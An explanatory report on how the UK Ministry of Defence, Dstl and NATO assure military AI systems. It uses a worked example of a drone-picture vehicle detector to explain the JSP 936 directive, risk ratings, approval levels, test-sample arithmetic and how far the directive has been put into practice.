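# AI assurance in the UK Ministry of Defence, Dstl and NATO

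## What is AI assurance, and who carries it out in British defence and NATO?

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dependable enough for a stated use. Engineers have long done similar work for aircraft controls and railway signals. Armed forces now need it for software that picks out objects in drone footage, plans routes or helps staff sort documents. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence and its research laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), are mainly responsible for it. NATO has a review board for AI and a network of affiliated test centres.

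Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide last updated in December 2021, describes assurance as a compelling case, built from structured evidence, that a system is trustworthy. The case gives confidence but not a guarantee. It should include evidence against the system as well as for it. Testers try to make the system misbehave, and if they find no failures, they probably have not looked hard enough. The term is still not fully settled. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 panel members asked for the Ministry's next policy document to explain what "AI Assurance" means.

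More assurance costs more money. How much a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how bad a failure would be, how many copies are in service and for how long. A transatlantic airliner needs more assurance than a handful of devices that are used briefly and would do little harm if they failed.

### A vehicle detector in desert and snow

Suppose a company builds software that finds military vehicles in drone pictures. The software relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts those settings until the program's answers match a set of labelled examples. The company's examples all come from deserts, but the army then wants to use the software in northern Norway in winter.

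Verification means checking that a system meets its requirements. If the contract requires the detector to find 90% of vehicles, testers run it on pictures with known answers and count how many it finds. Validation means checking that the system meets its users' needs. The detector could pass verification on desert pictures but fail validation because the soldiers need it to work in snow. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, known as Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936, uses the same definitions. Dstl also distinguishes a test, which checks a single function against a pass mark, from an evaluation, which combines many tests with trial use to reach an overall judgement. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation are together abbreviated as TEVV.

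The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed, and has been shown, to work acceptably. For the detector it would cover terrain, season, light, altitude and type of camera. The company cannot add snow to the domain until tests have shown that the detector works acceptably in snow. The Ministry of Defence warns that even inside the domain, nobody can guarantee that an AI system will make no errors. Dstl also asks testers to consider inputs from faulty equipment, such as a broken camera, and inputs that an enemy has altered to fool the software.

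A single score can hide all this. Suppose the detector finds the vehicles in 950 of 1,000 test pictures taken in the desert and 60 of 100 taken in the snow. Its combined score is 1,010 out of 1,100, or about 92%. That meets the contract's 90% requirement, although the detector misses four in ten vehicles in the snow, where the army wants to use it. Dstl therefore recommends measuring test coverage by the conditions that matter in use, for instance by including roughly equal numbers of pictures from each type of environment.

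An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. For the detector, the top claim might be that it is acceptable for pointing out possible vehicles to a human analyst, over snow, in daylight. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would cover the training pictures, the test results, the camera and the analyst's ability to catch mistakes.

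Certification is a formal finding by a recognised body that a product or process meets a standard. A certificate is easier to pass between buyers than a long argument, but it is useful only if a good standard exists. Assurance normally relies on recognised good practice. Dstl wrote in 2021 that there was not yet a consensus on good practice for AI, so developers had to argue each case separately. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence still described its understanding of assurance standards as evolving.

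### Why learning from data breaks the chain of evidence

In ordinary safety-critical software, programmers write out what the machine must do, and assessors can trace each requirement down to the code. The Ministry of Defence describes several levels: system-level requirements for what the whole system must achieve, high-level software requirements for what the software must do towards that, low-level requirements for how the software will do it, and finally the code and tests.

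For example, the system-level requirement for the motorised mount that holds the drone's camera is that it must not overheat. The high-level requirement could be that software cuts the motor's power above 80°C. The low-level requirement could be to read the temperature ten times a second and open a switch after two readings in a row above 80°C. A programmer writes a few lines of code to do this, and a tester feeds in readings of 79, 80 and 81°C. An assessor can trace the requirement to the code and test that satisfy it, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. The assessor can then find gaps where a requirement has no test, and code that needs explaining because no requirement calls for it.

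The detector also has a high-level requirement, which is to find vehicles. But nobody can write the low-level one, because that would mean setting down rules for what a tank under a net looks like from every angle and in every light. Instead, the company collects labelled pictures, and training converts them into numerical settings, none of which can be traced to a written requirement. According to the Ministry of Defence, traceability in both directions is often lost at the low level with AI, and machine learning in particular, and it becomes difficult to ensure that the software meets its requirements.

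Part of the missing specification is in the training data. Dstl points out that training examples partly express requirements, since a folder of labelled vehicle pictures amounts to an instruction to treat similar things as vehicles. If all the pictures show desert, they don't specify what the system should do in snow. Another part is in the loss function, the formula that scores mistakes during training. Somebody has to decide how heavily to count missing a tank compared with mistaking a tractor for one.

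The detector is also harder to repair. A programmer can look for the faulty line if the mount's software fails a test, but the detector has no such line, so its developers may have to try more pictures, different pictures or a different network. Retraining it on snow may also make it perform worse in the desert, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The Ministry of Defence therefore wants tests of old behaviour repeated after an update, alongside tests of new behaviour. It also cautions that AI can respond to features of the data that a person would not use. For example, the detector might rely on dark shadows against pale sand.

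Where a requirement for an AI system can be broken down into lower-level ones in the usual way, the Ministry still expects developers to trace it as they would for any other software. Where it cannot, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. They must also look for hazards that the AI introduces, including faults in the data, and report new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, who can add protection outside the network. Dstl gives the example of a simple conventional monitor that replaces a failed output with a safe default. Such a monitor makes the system's safety less dependent on the network.

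This is weaker evidence than a traced requirement because it is inferred from samples. The Ministry of Defence accepts that an AI system's individual decisions may be impossible to explain, but argues that testing can still establish the overall level of risk. That seems right as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use. Even many tests in the desert would not establish the risk in snow. There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. Dstl called this an unanswered question in 2021, and JSP 936 has no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate.

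### One use, or everything a model can do

The detector has one task, whereas general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no task fixed in advance and are evaluated differently. Evaluators try to find out what such a model can do for any user, including whether it could help somebody mount a cyberattack. Assurance for one use covers the model together with the instructions, data, staff and consequences specific to that use.

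Neither exercise can replace the other. A headquarters can learn little from high scores on general tests about whether a model will leave a vital item out of an intelligence summary, and nothing about cyberattacks from even a perfect record of writing summaries. Whether JSP 936 applies depends on how a model is used. The Ministry of Defence applies the directive to language models in human resources applications but excludes common office tools whose output carries little risk, even though both may use the same sort of model.

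Official plans have started to merge the two ideas. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter of 10 June from the Defence Secretary and the department's most senior leaders, commits them to working with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, to explore ways of rapidly evaluating "any model, from any supplier for any task". A shared set of tools could well reduce the cost of such evaluation, but covering "any task" would still be expensive, because each new task has its own users, conditions and tolerable errors, and somebody has to collect evidence about them.

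### The bodies and their powers

The Ministry of Defence writes its own rules for military AI, buys or builds the systems and approves their use. Its AI policy, JSP 936, binds staff directly and suppliers through their contracts. Responsibility for AI is spread across the department, which said in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy that AI had "no single overall owner".

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) sets policy on AI and ethics, and project teams must refer the most ethically risky projects to it. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) gives technical guidance, but by its own account it also exists to champion AI and deliver projects, so it is hardly a neutral inspector. The DAIC comes under the Ministry's digital chief, whose post is in the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the department that develops and delivers equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints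 new Chief Digital and Information Officer*.

Dstl belongs to the same group. It has around 4,800 staff, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. It supports assurance with research and expert advice, but senior officials, committees and, in exceptional cases, ministers decide whether to approve a risky AI project.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) has the task of putting the alliance's principles for responsible military AI into practice. Its members represent the allied countries and come from government, universities, companies or civil society, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*. The board has been developing a certification standard, but its work does not by itself bind British projects. The Ministry of Defence has committed only to letting the results inform its own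 directive and guidance.

The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) is a NATO agency for start-ups. It runs competitions for companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses, and supports the winners through its accelerator sites and test centres. Each country still decides whether its own forces will field the winners' technology.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian body that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its work covers safety and security research, model evaluation and international coordination, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* highlighted AISI's partnership with Dstl. AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office, having moved there as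 part of the break-up of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the UK Government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* on 22 July 2026.

AISI depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Commons debate in May 2026 in which an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient. The minister replied in part that regulations already cover AI at the point of use. In September the Financial Times reported that the American developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* repeated the report.

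### Milestones, 2021 to 2026

The NATO dates come from NATO's own timeline.

- October 2021: NATO defence ministers endorse the alliance's first AI strategy, which contains its principles of responsible use.
- 15 June 2022: the Ministry of Defence publishes its AI strategy and ethical principles, the subject of the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).
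- October 2022: NATO defence ministers endorse the creation of DARB.
- February 2023: DARB meets for the first time and starts work on a certification standard.
- November 2023: the British government founds the AI Safety Institute, now AISI.
- November 2024: the Ministry of Defence issues Part 1 of JSP 936.
- March 2026: the DAIC's AI Model Arena, a scheme for testing suppliers' models, goes live, as noted in Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.
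- July 2026: the government moves responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office.

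## What must happen before the Ministry of Defence uses an AI system?

Before the Ministry of Defence uses an AI system, the project team must assess its ethical risks, get approval from somebody senior enough to accept them, and test the system in the conditions it will operate in. Once the system is in service, the team must monitor it and retest it after changes. The ministry's *JSP 936 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out these duties. Part 1 is the directive. Part 2 is a risk assessment toolkit that is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page in an online training tool that King's College London made with Dstl.

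### From five principles to a directive

The directive grew out of *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI. The Ministry argued there that an AI project's problems may come from how the system works rather than what it is for, so it keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It concedes that some ideas might be impossible to carry out safely and ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team can make a given idea acceptable by following the process.

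The policy has five ethical principles, which the Ministry developed with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government team. In the directive they became duties:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. The people to consider include civilians and the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identified humans must answer for what the system does and have a defined way of controlling it.
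- Understanding: everybody who works with the system must understand it well enough for their own role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must act in advance against unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: teams must be able to show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

"Reliable" here means that the system performs acceptably in its intended conditions, even if some of its outputs are unpredictable. A robust system also responds sensibly to inputs it was not designed for.

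The principles can conflict. Showing many people how a vehicle detector works would improve their understanding, but it might teach an enemy how to fool it. The Ministry expects teams to balance the principles for each use and, where secrecy rules out a full explanation, to find another way to give people enough understanding.

These requirements may soon change. The Ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026. In their June 2026 letter, the department's leaders also promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI. Some of the directive's terms are already out of date. It assigns duties to "Top Level Budget" organisations, the old name for the department's main parts, but the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System Guidance Framework* (2026) refers to four top-level "Defence Areas".

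### What is compulsory, and for which systems

The Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to apply as far as possible. For example, a team must test its system across the whole operational design domain (ODD), but providing evidence that it has done enough testing is only a "should". The team must still demonstrate performance with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, so a team with no argument that its testing was sufficient would probably be in breach.

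The Ministry accepts that some AI systems cannot meet every requirement, so it lets teams tailor the directive, including requirements worded as "must". Teams that do this must assess the extra risk and manage it alongside the project's other ethical risks. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state" and asks teams that cannot yet comply to plan a route to compliance. This is realistic, since many of the supporting tools were unfinished when the directive appeared. But the Ministry does not single out any requirement as too important to tailor, and tailoring has no approval procedure of its own, so the limits on it depend largely on whoever reviews the risk.

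The directive defines AI broadly, as machines doing tasks that normally need human intelligence. It applies to all the department's staff, from researchers to end users, from the moment somebody sees that a project might use AI. Older systems should comply as far as possible. The directive covers language models for personnel work, planning aids for commanders, and software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and low-risk office assistants. A language model that helped to rank candidates for promotion would therefore be covered, but one that tidied up the wording of a canteen notice would not. Staff remain responsible for checking the output of the excluded tools.

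Bought software must inspire as much confidence as software that the Ministry builds itself, and AI from allies must satisfy British policy.

### Getting a vehicle detector approved

In the earlier example, the army wants to use software to look for military vehicles in drone pictures taken over snow in northern Norway. The software will mark possible vehicles on a screen, and a human analyst will decide what they are.

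Each of the department's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), and every AI project must identify its RAISO. The detector's would be the Army's. The senior owner of a medium- or high-risk project must also inform the RAISO about it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), RAISOs make sure that the right processes exist and that problems reach the right people, but they do not develop, test or certify systems. Naming a RAISO therefore does not give the detector an independent examiner. For large or ethically risky projects, the directive recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance.

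The team must take legal advice and carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start. It must repeat the assessment whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the risks have changed. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a two-stage toolkit that Dstl developed for this assessment. In the first stage, the team identifies the main benefits, risks and safeguards. If the risk is rated medium or higher, the second stage involves specialists and the people the system affects. A log records the risks, safeguards and intended benefits.

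The first stage starts with five questions, set out in *The UK's AI Principles*, another page of the King's College training tool. For the detector, the answers might run as follows:

1. What is the team trying to achieve? Analysts have more drone video than they can watch, and the detector would help them find vehicles in it.
2. Why use AI? Nobody can write rules that describe a tank under netting. The alternative is to hire more analysts.
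3. Who might it affect? Analysts, the soldiers who rely on their reports, and civilians whose tractors might look like military vehicles.
4. Where will the army use it? Over snow, in daylight, with one type of drone and camera.
5. How might it fail, and with what consequences? A missed tank could lead a patrol into an ambush. A false alarm could, a few decisions later, contribute to an attack on a farmer.

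The team should also consider the harm of not using the detector, because tired analysts also miss tanks. It can look for similar projects in the Ministry's library of past cases. Urgent projects may need different arrangements for handling and owning risk, but they still need the assessment. According to the training page, acting faster than an opponent gives no strategic advantage if the action is stupid.

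The team then rates the project's risk based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
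| Moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

The Second Permanent Secretary is one of the department's most senior civil servants. The directive's table appears to put critical and severe in a single entry, which is easy to misread. *The UK's AI Principles* lists four ratings and leaves out "severe", whereas CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, lists five. The toolkit that Dstl presented in 2024 added to the confusion by using a different scale, which included "medium", "high" and "very high". A team that scored its project "high" would have had to work out whether that meant major or severe, and different people approve projects at those two ratings.

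The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Suppose the detector would be rated major on its own but moderate with an analyst checking every mark. The Army could then approve it without going to a defence-wide committee. But the lower rating is right only if analysts catch the detector's mistakes, and nobody has tested that at the start of a project. A careful team would revisit the rating after trials with analysts.

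AI with kinetic effects, such as AI in weapons, and AI in novel and contentious applications merit special attention, whatever their size or cost. The detector might otherwise seem to fall into neither group, but if it were connected to a weapon, the team would have to reassess the risks and re-examine how humans control the system and who is accountable for it. The team would also have to refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and notify the Defence AI Centre if the ethical risk were high enough to need an owner at the top of the department. The Ministry of Defence words this condition loosely, so it is not clear whether every weapons project must go to the unit or only the riskiest. A year later, the Ministry wrote only that high-risk, novel or contentious uses "may" need sign-off at very senior levels, including by ministers.

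### Building and testing the detector

The detector's requirements must describe where and how it will operate, including the mix of conditions in its training and test pictures. The team must then carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which using AI could cause harm. One hazard might be ice on the camera lens, which blurs the picture so that the network detects no vehicles and the screen shows an empty road. Another might be too few training pictures of vehicles painted white. Once they know about the ice, those responsible for the whole system's safety could add a lens heater, or a simple sensor that warns the analyst when the picture is too blurred to use.

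Next the team needs three separate sets of pictures. Developers use training data to adjust the network's settings and test data to judge whether they have trained it enough. A separate team then uses verification data to check the finished model. Developers who keep adjusting the model after looking at test scores will gradually fit it to the test pictures, even if they never train on them. The separate team's score is more trustworthy because the developers could not fit the model to its pictures.

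The Ministry of Defence requires independent data sets, and recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. Randomly splitting one collection of images into three sets does not always make them independent. For example, a drone filming a parked tank for a minute can produce over a thousand nearly identical frames. If some are in the training set and others in the verification set, the detector can score well simply by recognising that tank on that road.

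The pictures should also be relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurate. Complete data cover the range of inputs the detector could meet. To balance the data, the team may need to depart from real-life proportions. If one type of missile launcher makes up only one in 5,000 vehicles, the detector may hardly learn to recognise it without extra examples. Accuracy includes using pictures from a camera like the one on the drone and drawing the labels tightly around the vehicles. The team must also record where all the data came from, partly because an enemy could plant misleading examples in them.

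Testing must cover conditions in the middle of the ODD, at its edges and outside it. For the detector, the middle might be parked vehicles on open snow at noon. Edge cases would include dusk, light snowfall and a tank half hidden by trees. Conditions outside the domain might include a blizzard, a night flight or a failed camera. Nobody expects the detector to find vehicles in a blizzard, but the team must define a safe response, such as warning the analyst that the results are unreliable, and show that the detector gives it. The team must also consider what an enemy might do, such as painting vehicles to fool the network.

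If software was built for civilian use, the team must also identify how military conditions differ from civilian ones and test how far performance drops. The Ministry calls this difference the "military delta". For example, a detector that an insurance company used to count parked cars has probably never been used on vehicles that were deliberately hidden.

Future users must take part in developing and testing the system. The team must also analyse how the human and the AI divide the work, and show that a human remains accountable for the outcome. This is important for the detector because its moderate rating depends on the analyst. If the software marks 400 objects an hour and 390 are rocks, the analyst may start dismissing detections without looking at them.

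### Monitoring, retesting and halting

Approval covers only the conditions in which the team has shown acceptable performance. Once the detector is in service, the army must monitor whether conditions are still inside the ODD and whether the detector still performs well enough. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as its surroundings change or adversaries adapt. The Ministry requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate and leaves each project to decide what that is.

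Conditions are fairly easy to check, since somebody can look up the weather and the camera model. Performance is harder to check because, while the analyst can spot and reject a false alarm, nobody will know about a missed tank unless somebody finds it another way. To measure how often the detector misses tanks, the army would have to have people search a sample of video without the software's help, and keep paying for this as long as the detector is in service.

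The team must test the detector again after retraining it or moving it to a new processor or a different drone, to show that it still works satisfactorily. If the organisation that developed the detector hands it to the one that will use it, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk.

The Ministry of Defence also requires teams to safely stop developing or using a system if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there is a catastrophic risk. They may resume only when they can manage the risk sufficiently. They must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. If the detector started marking ambulances as troop carriers, the army would have to switch it off, even in the middle of an exercise. The directive does not specify who must give the order or how many such mistakes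 would require it. A project team would do well to settle both before deploying the detector.

Finally, the executive board of each main organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance every year, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The statement covers the whole organisation, so it cannot serve as a certificate for any single project. The Army's statement, for example, would cover the detector along with every other Army AI project.

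### Judging whether the evidence is good enough

The Ministry distinguishes the risk that an AI system will fail from "assurance risk", which comes from the assurance process itself. Assurance can be misleading when requirements are imprecise, when nobody can trace them into the software, or when the system is very complex, behaves unpredictably in individual cases or changes as it learns. The detector has most of these problems, so its testers could do everything right and still approve a bad system.

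The Ministry concludes that these problems make the risk too great in some applications, and that AI "must not be adopted" there. This is the closest the directive comes to an outright prohibition, but it does not name the applications. Where the assurance risk is tolerable, the amount of assurance work must be proportionate to the harm that wrong outputs could do.

A team whose system replaces people or older technology may also be able to argue its case by showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE), provided the existing performance targets are acceptable. The detector doesn't have to be perfect if it creates no more risk than the analysts did when they searched the video alone. The comparison is fair in principle, since analysts make mistakes too, but an average can hide conditions in which the new system is much worse. Suppose analysts miss 10 vehicles in 100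 whatever the weather, while the detector misses 2 in 100 in clear air and 40 in 100 in falling snow. If a tenth of the vehicles appear in falling snow, the detector misses 5.8 in 100 overall (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40), far fewer than the analysts. But in falling snow it misses four times as many as they do, and the enemy may choose to move in those conditions.

The comparison also needs a measured record of how well people did the job before, which many offices do not keep. People make different mistakes, so one analyst may spot a tank that another overlooked, but every copy of the detector is likely to miss the same tank.

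### What a number would cost

The Ministry of Defence asks for confidence in proportion to risk but gives no figures. A single threshold for both personnel software and missile defence would make little sense. The arithmetic below helps to show how much testing a given claim requires. It is standard statistics and does not come from JSP 936.

In the iced-over lens example, the detector should warn the analyst, and it fails if it reports an empty road instead. The testers want to show that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. If trials are independent and each has a chance p of failure, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A detector that really failed 1% of the time would pass 100 trials in a row about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is roughly 0.37, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

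For 95% confidence, the testers need a run so long that a detector with a 1% failure rate would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, this is 2.9957 ÷ 0.01005, or 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure. For p = 0.001, the result is 2,994.2, so they need 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

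Good systems can fail such a test. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim.

If every trial needs its own flight and a crew can fly four a day, 299 trials take 75 days and 2,995 take just over two years. Those trials provide evidence about only one kind of failure in one set of conditions. Simulated pictures are cheaper, but the team must analyse how they differ from real ones. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record the point that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must include technical assurance.

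The calculation also relies on assumptions that tend to fail in war. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 299 frames from one icy lens are closer to a single trial than to 299. It also assumes that test conditions match those in service, so a test without failures in January may be weak evidence of how the detector will perform in slush in April. Retraining the detector produces a new system, to which the old count no longer fully applies.

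An adversary undermines estimates of the failure rate the most, because an enemy does not pick situations at random. Suppose that one camouflage pattern in 1,000 makes the detector overlook a tank. Against patterns chosen at random, it would fail 0.1% of the time. But if the enemy discovers that pattern and paints it on every tank, the detector may fail nearly every time. Thousands of properly run trials would not have prevented this. The Ministry requires teams to look for likely attacks, limit the openings for them and report known weaknesses to the person who owns the risk, but these steps don't produce a failure rate, because nobody knows how hard the enemy will search for weaknesses.

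Fixed numbers would therefore not make the detector safe, but they would show when there is too little evidence. For example, 200 trials are too few to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, however senior the person who accepts it. The Ministry could set a minimum amount of testing for each risk rating and still leave the final judgement to risk owners. At present, risk owners have to decide for themselves how much testing is proportionate, and two of them could reasonably reach very different answers about the same detector.

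### Can testing replace explanation?

Some people would object that no amount of testing can make up for not knowing why a system does what it does. A detector that finds tanks by their dark shadows may pass every test on sunny days and then fail under cloud. Somebody who knew about the shadows would predict this failure, which can't be predicted from the test scores alone. The overall error rate also gives an analyst little help with a particular mark on the screen. If the mark contributes to an attack on a civilian, investigators will want to know what went wrong in that case, which the error rate does not show.

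The Ministry of Defence says in paragraph 60 of the directive that "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It therefore holds that testing can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain an individual decision. The department can then judge whether the benefits justify that risk.

This answer works well for the detector's everyday work, where it makes thousands of similar decisions and people can check a sample of them. It is weaker for rare events, which require impractically large samples, and for enemies who adapt, because their changes make the failure rate much less meaningful. Knowing about the shadows would help most in these cases. Explanations also have limits, since software can give a convincing but wrong account of its decision, so a team would have to test those accounts as well.

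Besides testing, the Ministry requires that people who work with an AI system understand it well enough to use it responsibly, even if they cannot follow each decision. *Principles into Practice*, a page of the King's College training tool, goes further for autonomous weapons. It calls for training that lets operators understand how the weapons make decisions, and for designs that humans can follow. The directive recommends that all models come with suitable explanations of their output and a measure of its uncertainty. For example, the detector's screen could outline the part of the picture that triggered each mark and show how confident the software is. An analyst who saw an outline around a shadow rather than a vehicle would have reason to doubt the mark. But these features are only a "should" in the directive, so the army could put the detector into service without them.

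## Has the Ministry put its directive into practice?

The Ministry of Defence has only partly put its directive, JSP 936, into practice. Within a year of publishing it, the Ministry had a senior officer for responsible AI in each of its main organisations, and project teams have since received templates for recording what their models can do. But the Ministry is short of specialists who can judge the evidence, and its standard contracts do not cover the data and models that keep an AI system working. Outsiders have almost no way of checking whether a particular project has complied.

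### Appointments and annual statements

By October 2025, 17 organisations had a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), according to the Ministry of Defence. They include the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, the Oil and Pipeline Agency and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker owned by the Ministry. A minority of the organisations said they were not yet using AI and would adopt the Defence AI Centre's guidance when they had a use for it.

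The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to start. According to the MOD (2024) minutes, both briefed the Ministry's ethics panel in May 2024, six months before the directive became public. The Army was setting up its own AI centre, partly to find out what AI projects it had. The submarine agency was fitting AI into safety procedures that already governed how much risk it would tolerate. The discussion included a warning that ethical risk assessments should not become a tick-box exercise.

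The RAISOs reported some progress in their first annual statements, which the Ministry summarised in October 2025. Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had built the directive's requirements into their existing assurance procedures, as the Ministry had asked. In a few places, working-level "Responsible AI Officers" passed on new guidance, reported incidents and took problems to the RAISO. The Ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage".

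The claim that governance has kept up is hard to check because each RAISO writes about their own organisation, and the Ministry published only a summary of what they wrote. The summary does not give the number of AI projects, how many had each risk rating, or how many the Ministry had halted. A reader could learn that the Army has a responsible officer, but not whether anybody had counted the tanks its vehicle detector missed in snow. The summary ends by promising to carry out "the report's recommendations", but does not list any.

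*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025, and on focus groups with the public sector and industry. Imperial College London supported the study. Participants from government and the wider public sector described AI assurance in defence as "nascent" and "not mature". They saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses the safety, performance and legality of technology in general.

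The fifteen interviews were a small sample and also covered policing and the intelligence agencies. But the harshest descriptions came from people in the public sector, who had little to gain by criticising defence, and those descriptions are consistent with the Ministry's own phrase, "formative stage". One interviewee said that people in defence saw assurance as standing still and thinking about a problem, and valued it less than "running toward delivery", an attitude that would be difficult to detect in an annual statement.

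The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few companies sold assurance, so they built their own expertise. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, released one of its tools, Bailo, for others to use. Bailo stores AI models with short documents describing them, and each document goes through a technical review and a policy review. Defence is much larger than the agencies, which tends to fragment its governance, and it has fewer AI experts and less access to secure computing.

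### Too few people to judge the evidence

Every RAISO statement identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main problem. In some organisations, the technical experts who advise the RAISO do so on top of their main jobs. The Ministry found that this had worked well for selected projects but that larger organisations with many AI projects would need dedicated teams.

The shortage matters because risk owners have to decide whether the evidence is adequate. A risk owner without testing experience might not ask how many different tanks appear in a company's verification pictures, and could approve the detector in good faith even if every picture showed the same parked tank.

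The House of Commons Defence Committee had already raised the problem in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. According to CSIS, the committee's 2025 inquiry found a shortage of AI staff and that AI expertise had little influence on procurement decisions. The consultancy Guidehouse adds that in early 2025 the committee noted several missed targets in the Ministry's digital strategy and expected cultural change to take longer than planned. The directive had been public for only a few months by then, so these findings describe the Ministry's starting point. The RAISOs' statements later that year are better evidence that the shortage persisted.

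The Ministry has begun to train its buyers. Its commercial innovation team, Commercial X, worked with the Defence AI Centre on a course called "How to buy AI", and the first recruits joined a wider skills programme in March 2025. In her brief for CSIS, Di Cooke praises this work but doubts that it can keep up with the number of AI purchases ahead. She wants basic training for all procurement staff, because suppliers increasingly put AI in products that buyers don't think of as AI. She also wants specialist training for those who manage riskier purchases.

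### Templates, a handbook and the missing Part 2

Project teams depend more on written guidance when experts are scarce. In early 2026 the Defence AI Centre published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. Whittaker describes it in *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. The handbook covers an AI system from the start of a project to monitoring in service. Its process map lists the recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and when to take a problem from the development team to the project's senior owner or the RAISO. Under the handbook, assurance is a cycle in which teams reassess the risks and benefits as the system changes.

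The handbook's templates include model cards, system cards and data cards. A model card is a short document about what a model is for, how well it performs, and its risks and limitations. A system card covers the risks and surroundings of the whole system in which the model works.

The vehicle detector's model card might record that the network found 95% of vehicles in desert pictures and 60% in snow. The data card could record which drones took the pictures and where. The system card would cover the camera, the warning for an iced-over lens and the analyst who checks every mark. The army needs all three because even an accurate model card could mislead it if the analyst has stopped checking the marks.

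Cards also make it easier for a second team to reuse a model, because that team can see what the first team tested. But a card only records evidence, so if nobody tested the detector at dusk, even a completed card will lack that evidence, and somebody has to notice the gap.

The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote. Leaving it until last is awkward because the directive requires legal advice and an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project. Teams inside the Ministry can use its internal toolkit in the meantime, but suppliers have less guidance.

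That toolkit belongs to Part 2 of the directive. In the cover note to Part 1, the Ministry of Defence said it would develop the Part 2 guidance during 2024. It had already given staff five preliminary products: guidance on the RAISO's role, a template model card, a framework for managing ethical risk, sets of assurance questions and a library of good practice. It planned to test these on live projects and then combine them in a digital Part 2.

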